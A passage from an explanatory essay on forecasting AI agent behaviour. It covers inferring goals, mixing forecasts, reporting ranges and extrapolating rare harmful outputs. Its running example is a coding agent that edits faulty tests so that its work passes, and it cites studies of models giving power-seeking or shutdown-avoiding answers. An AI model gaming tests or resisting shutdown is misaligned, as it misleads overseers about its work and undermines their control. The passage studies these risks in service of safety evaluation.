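The objection matters when those goals lead to different predictions. "Pass the tests" and "write correct programs" may fit ordinary tasks equally well, but they lead to different behaviour when a test is wrong, so tasks with faulty tests are especially useful for telling the two goals apart. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching systems act in realistic simulations, although they concede that a simulation may become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

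An agent's mistaken beliefs can also hide its goal. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to decode GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity into a map of the grid as the model represented it, including the walls, the goal and the model's own position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Those moves look more like mistakes about the grid than a lack of interest in the goal.

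However, the model's moves fit the decoded map slightly less well overall than the real grid, with 83% optimal on the map and 87% on the grid. Altering the model's internal activity at a single layer also didn't change its moves, so it isn't clear that the model uses the decoded information.

### Inferring the goal

If these tests suggest that an agent searches, the forecaster can try to infer its goal and calculate what it would do in a new situation. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning can estimate the goal as a set of weights on features, such as whether the code passes its tests and whether the agent edits those tests. The forecaster then treats these weights as the agent's utility function in a task with different options.

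For example, suppose again that the company finds work-arounds on 5% of the new agent's ordinary tasks. Starting from the old logs, we can match this figure and the 80% success rate by assigning a weight of 0.89 to passing the tests and an additional weight of 1.39 to editing them. If the agent can't pass the tests honestly, the same weights predict a work-around in 20% of runs.

The 20% forecast is a more useful warning than 2.5%, and it uses only data from ordinary tasks. But it is still far too low if the agent would keep passing 80% of the time. The agent could usually pass ordinary tests by honest work, so the logs contain little evidence of what it would do to pass when honest work isn't enough.

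Inverse reinforcement learning is most useful when the forecaster can list the relevant features and the new situation resembles the old ones. It fails when several goals explain the same behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that behaviour can't reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world without further assumptions. An agent that edits a test may want to pass by any means, or it may want a correct program and believe the test is wrong.

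A researcher who can design new environments can identify the agent's goal by experiment, but only if the agent sees everything relevant, maximises its utility and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues consider this unlikely for agents based on language models.

### Predicting the result without the route

Yudkowsky's essay describes a less demanding forecast, which predicts the outcome but not the actions that lead to it. A weak chess player can confidently predict that Garry Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster, even without being able to predict his next move. Similarly, someone whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can expect to arrive, even if they can't predict each turn. The passenger only has to know that the friend wants to get them there, plans well enough and knows the city.

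Yudkowsky calls the prediction that Kasparov will win "more specific than maximum entropy", because a vast number of final positions would prove it false. One reader objected that we can also predict where a pinball will end up without knowing its path. Another replied that we can work out where the pinball will end up from the probabilities of each bounce, but we can't predict Kasparov's win from the probabilities of each move unless we also know that he is trying to win.

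A third commenter pointed out that a system whose entropy increases moves towards a class that contains nearly all possible states, so predicting that it will end up there provides almost no information. We can judge an outcome forecast for an AI agent the same way, by how probable the outcome was under the reference distribution. A forecast of an 80% pass rate with the honest route closed is bold, because the old logs imply 2.5%.

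This approach is useful when the forecaster knows the goal and has seen the agent reach it in varied conditions. It fails if the forecaster is wrong about the goal or overestimates the agent's ability, or if an equally capable opponent is working against the agent. It also doesn't predict the agent's route or the side effects of that route, which may be what people care about most. We can infer the route in the closed-route test only because there is just one way left to pass.

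### Mixing forecasts

A forecaster who isn't sure whether an agent searches can average the two forecasts. If the probability of search is 10%, the chance of a work-around with the honest route closed is

0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 80% = 10.25%

Including the possibility of search makes the forecast only slightly worse if the agent doesn't search. If we score only whether the agent uses a work-around, the mixed forecast then has an expected log loss of 0.16 nats per run, compared with 0.12 for the proportional forecast. If the agent does search, the loss is 1.84 for the mixed forecast and 2.96 for the proportional one.

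The 10.25% forecast is suitable for a single run but misleading for a long series. Over 1,000 runs, the expected number of work-arounds is about 103, but the actual number will be near 25 or near 800. The forecaster should therefore keep the two forecasts separate and update their weights after every run. A work-around on the first run raises the probability of search from 10% to 78%, and the forecast for the next run to 63%. A first run without a work-around lowers the probability of search to 2.2%.

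With this updating, the forecaster's total log loss can't exceed that of the proportional forecast by more than 0.11 nats, or that of the search forecast by more than 2.30 nats, however many runs there are. These limits are minus the logarithms of the starting weights, 0.9 and 0.1.

A mixture is most useful when the forecaster can describe each possibility but can't yet tell which is true. The starting weight still depends on judgement, as it did when the forecaster was unsure how well a work-around would score. A mixture also covers only the possibilities included in it. If the agent uses work-arounds in 30% of runs, both forecasts are wrong and updating won't correct them.

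### Reporting a range

If nobody can defend a weight for search, the forecaster can report the full range of results that the known facts allow. For work-arounds, that range was 0 to 80% of tasks with the honest route open. With the route closed, it is 0 to 100%, unless the forecaster assumes the success rate stays at 80%.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how to calculate such ranges for an agent's choices. They assume that the agent correctly understands what its actions do in the environment where people have observed it, and that it picks the one it expects to work best. They then calculate which actions a forecaster can rule out after the environment changes.

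In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that level without the drug, and A worked for all of them and B for half. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond at that level, so the AI could believe anything about them. It might expect A to work for 40% to 100% of the new patients and B for 20% to 80%. Its estimate could favour B by up to 40 percentage points or A by up to 80, so we can't rule out either choice.

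If 90% of the original patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, A would work for at least 90% of the whole group and B for at most 55%, so we could predict that the AI would choose A.

The range widens if the AI pursues a proxy instead of the measured result. Suppose a good measured result has at least a 90% chance of also being good by the AI's own standard. In the original example, the AI could then favour B by up to 64 points or A by up to 82. If we know nothing about how the two standards are related, the data don't narrow the range.

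Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI knows that something has changed but not how, we can't rule out any choice it might make. Observations from several environments can narrow the range, which is another reason to run closed-route tests.

Ranges are most useful when a decision depends on the worst case, such as whether to let an agent make payments. They are often too wide for planning everyday work. They can also give false reassurance if an assumed limit isn't enforced.

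### Extrapolating rare behaviour

A company may test a model on 1,000 queries and then use it for millions. Even if the behaviour it worries about never appears in the test, the results may give some warning of it. A language model's output is partly random, so each query has some probability, perhaps tiny, of producing the behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated these probabilities and extrapolated from the ten highest. They found that each tenfold increase in the number of queries tends to shrink the logarithm of the highest probability towards zero by a constant factor.

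For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method based on a bell curve was too low 72% of the time. But some errors were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50.

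They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 90,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when the misaligned answer had never been the more likely one in the smaller test, which is when a forecast would be most useful. Answers to invented multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does in open-ended tasks.

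Measuring a tiny probability usually takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the altered model answers harmfully 10% of the time, and those answers are a thousand times less probable under the original model, so the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered model would be harmful, while 500 answers from the original would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful ones. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift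 how often a query drew harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

For more common behaviour, developers can have a new model respond to a sample of real conversations before they release it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that this correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 84% of cases across all tracked categories. It was less helpful for predicting the rate itself. The simulation's estimate was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate on average, which suggests that old logs are a strong starting point for this kind of forecast.

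*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such simulations become less informative as the behaviour gets rarer. It describes a method that provokes extreme use of computing resources and then estimates how often ordinary prompts would cause it.

Extrapolation is most useful when a company plans to use a model in the same way but on a much larger scale. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the kind of query, or users who adapt their queries to the model's answers. An agent that searches can cause a similar problem even if its users don't change. If none of the evaluation tasks includes a faulty test, the extrapolated trend won't show that the agent will switch to work-arounds when it encounters one.
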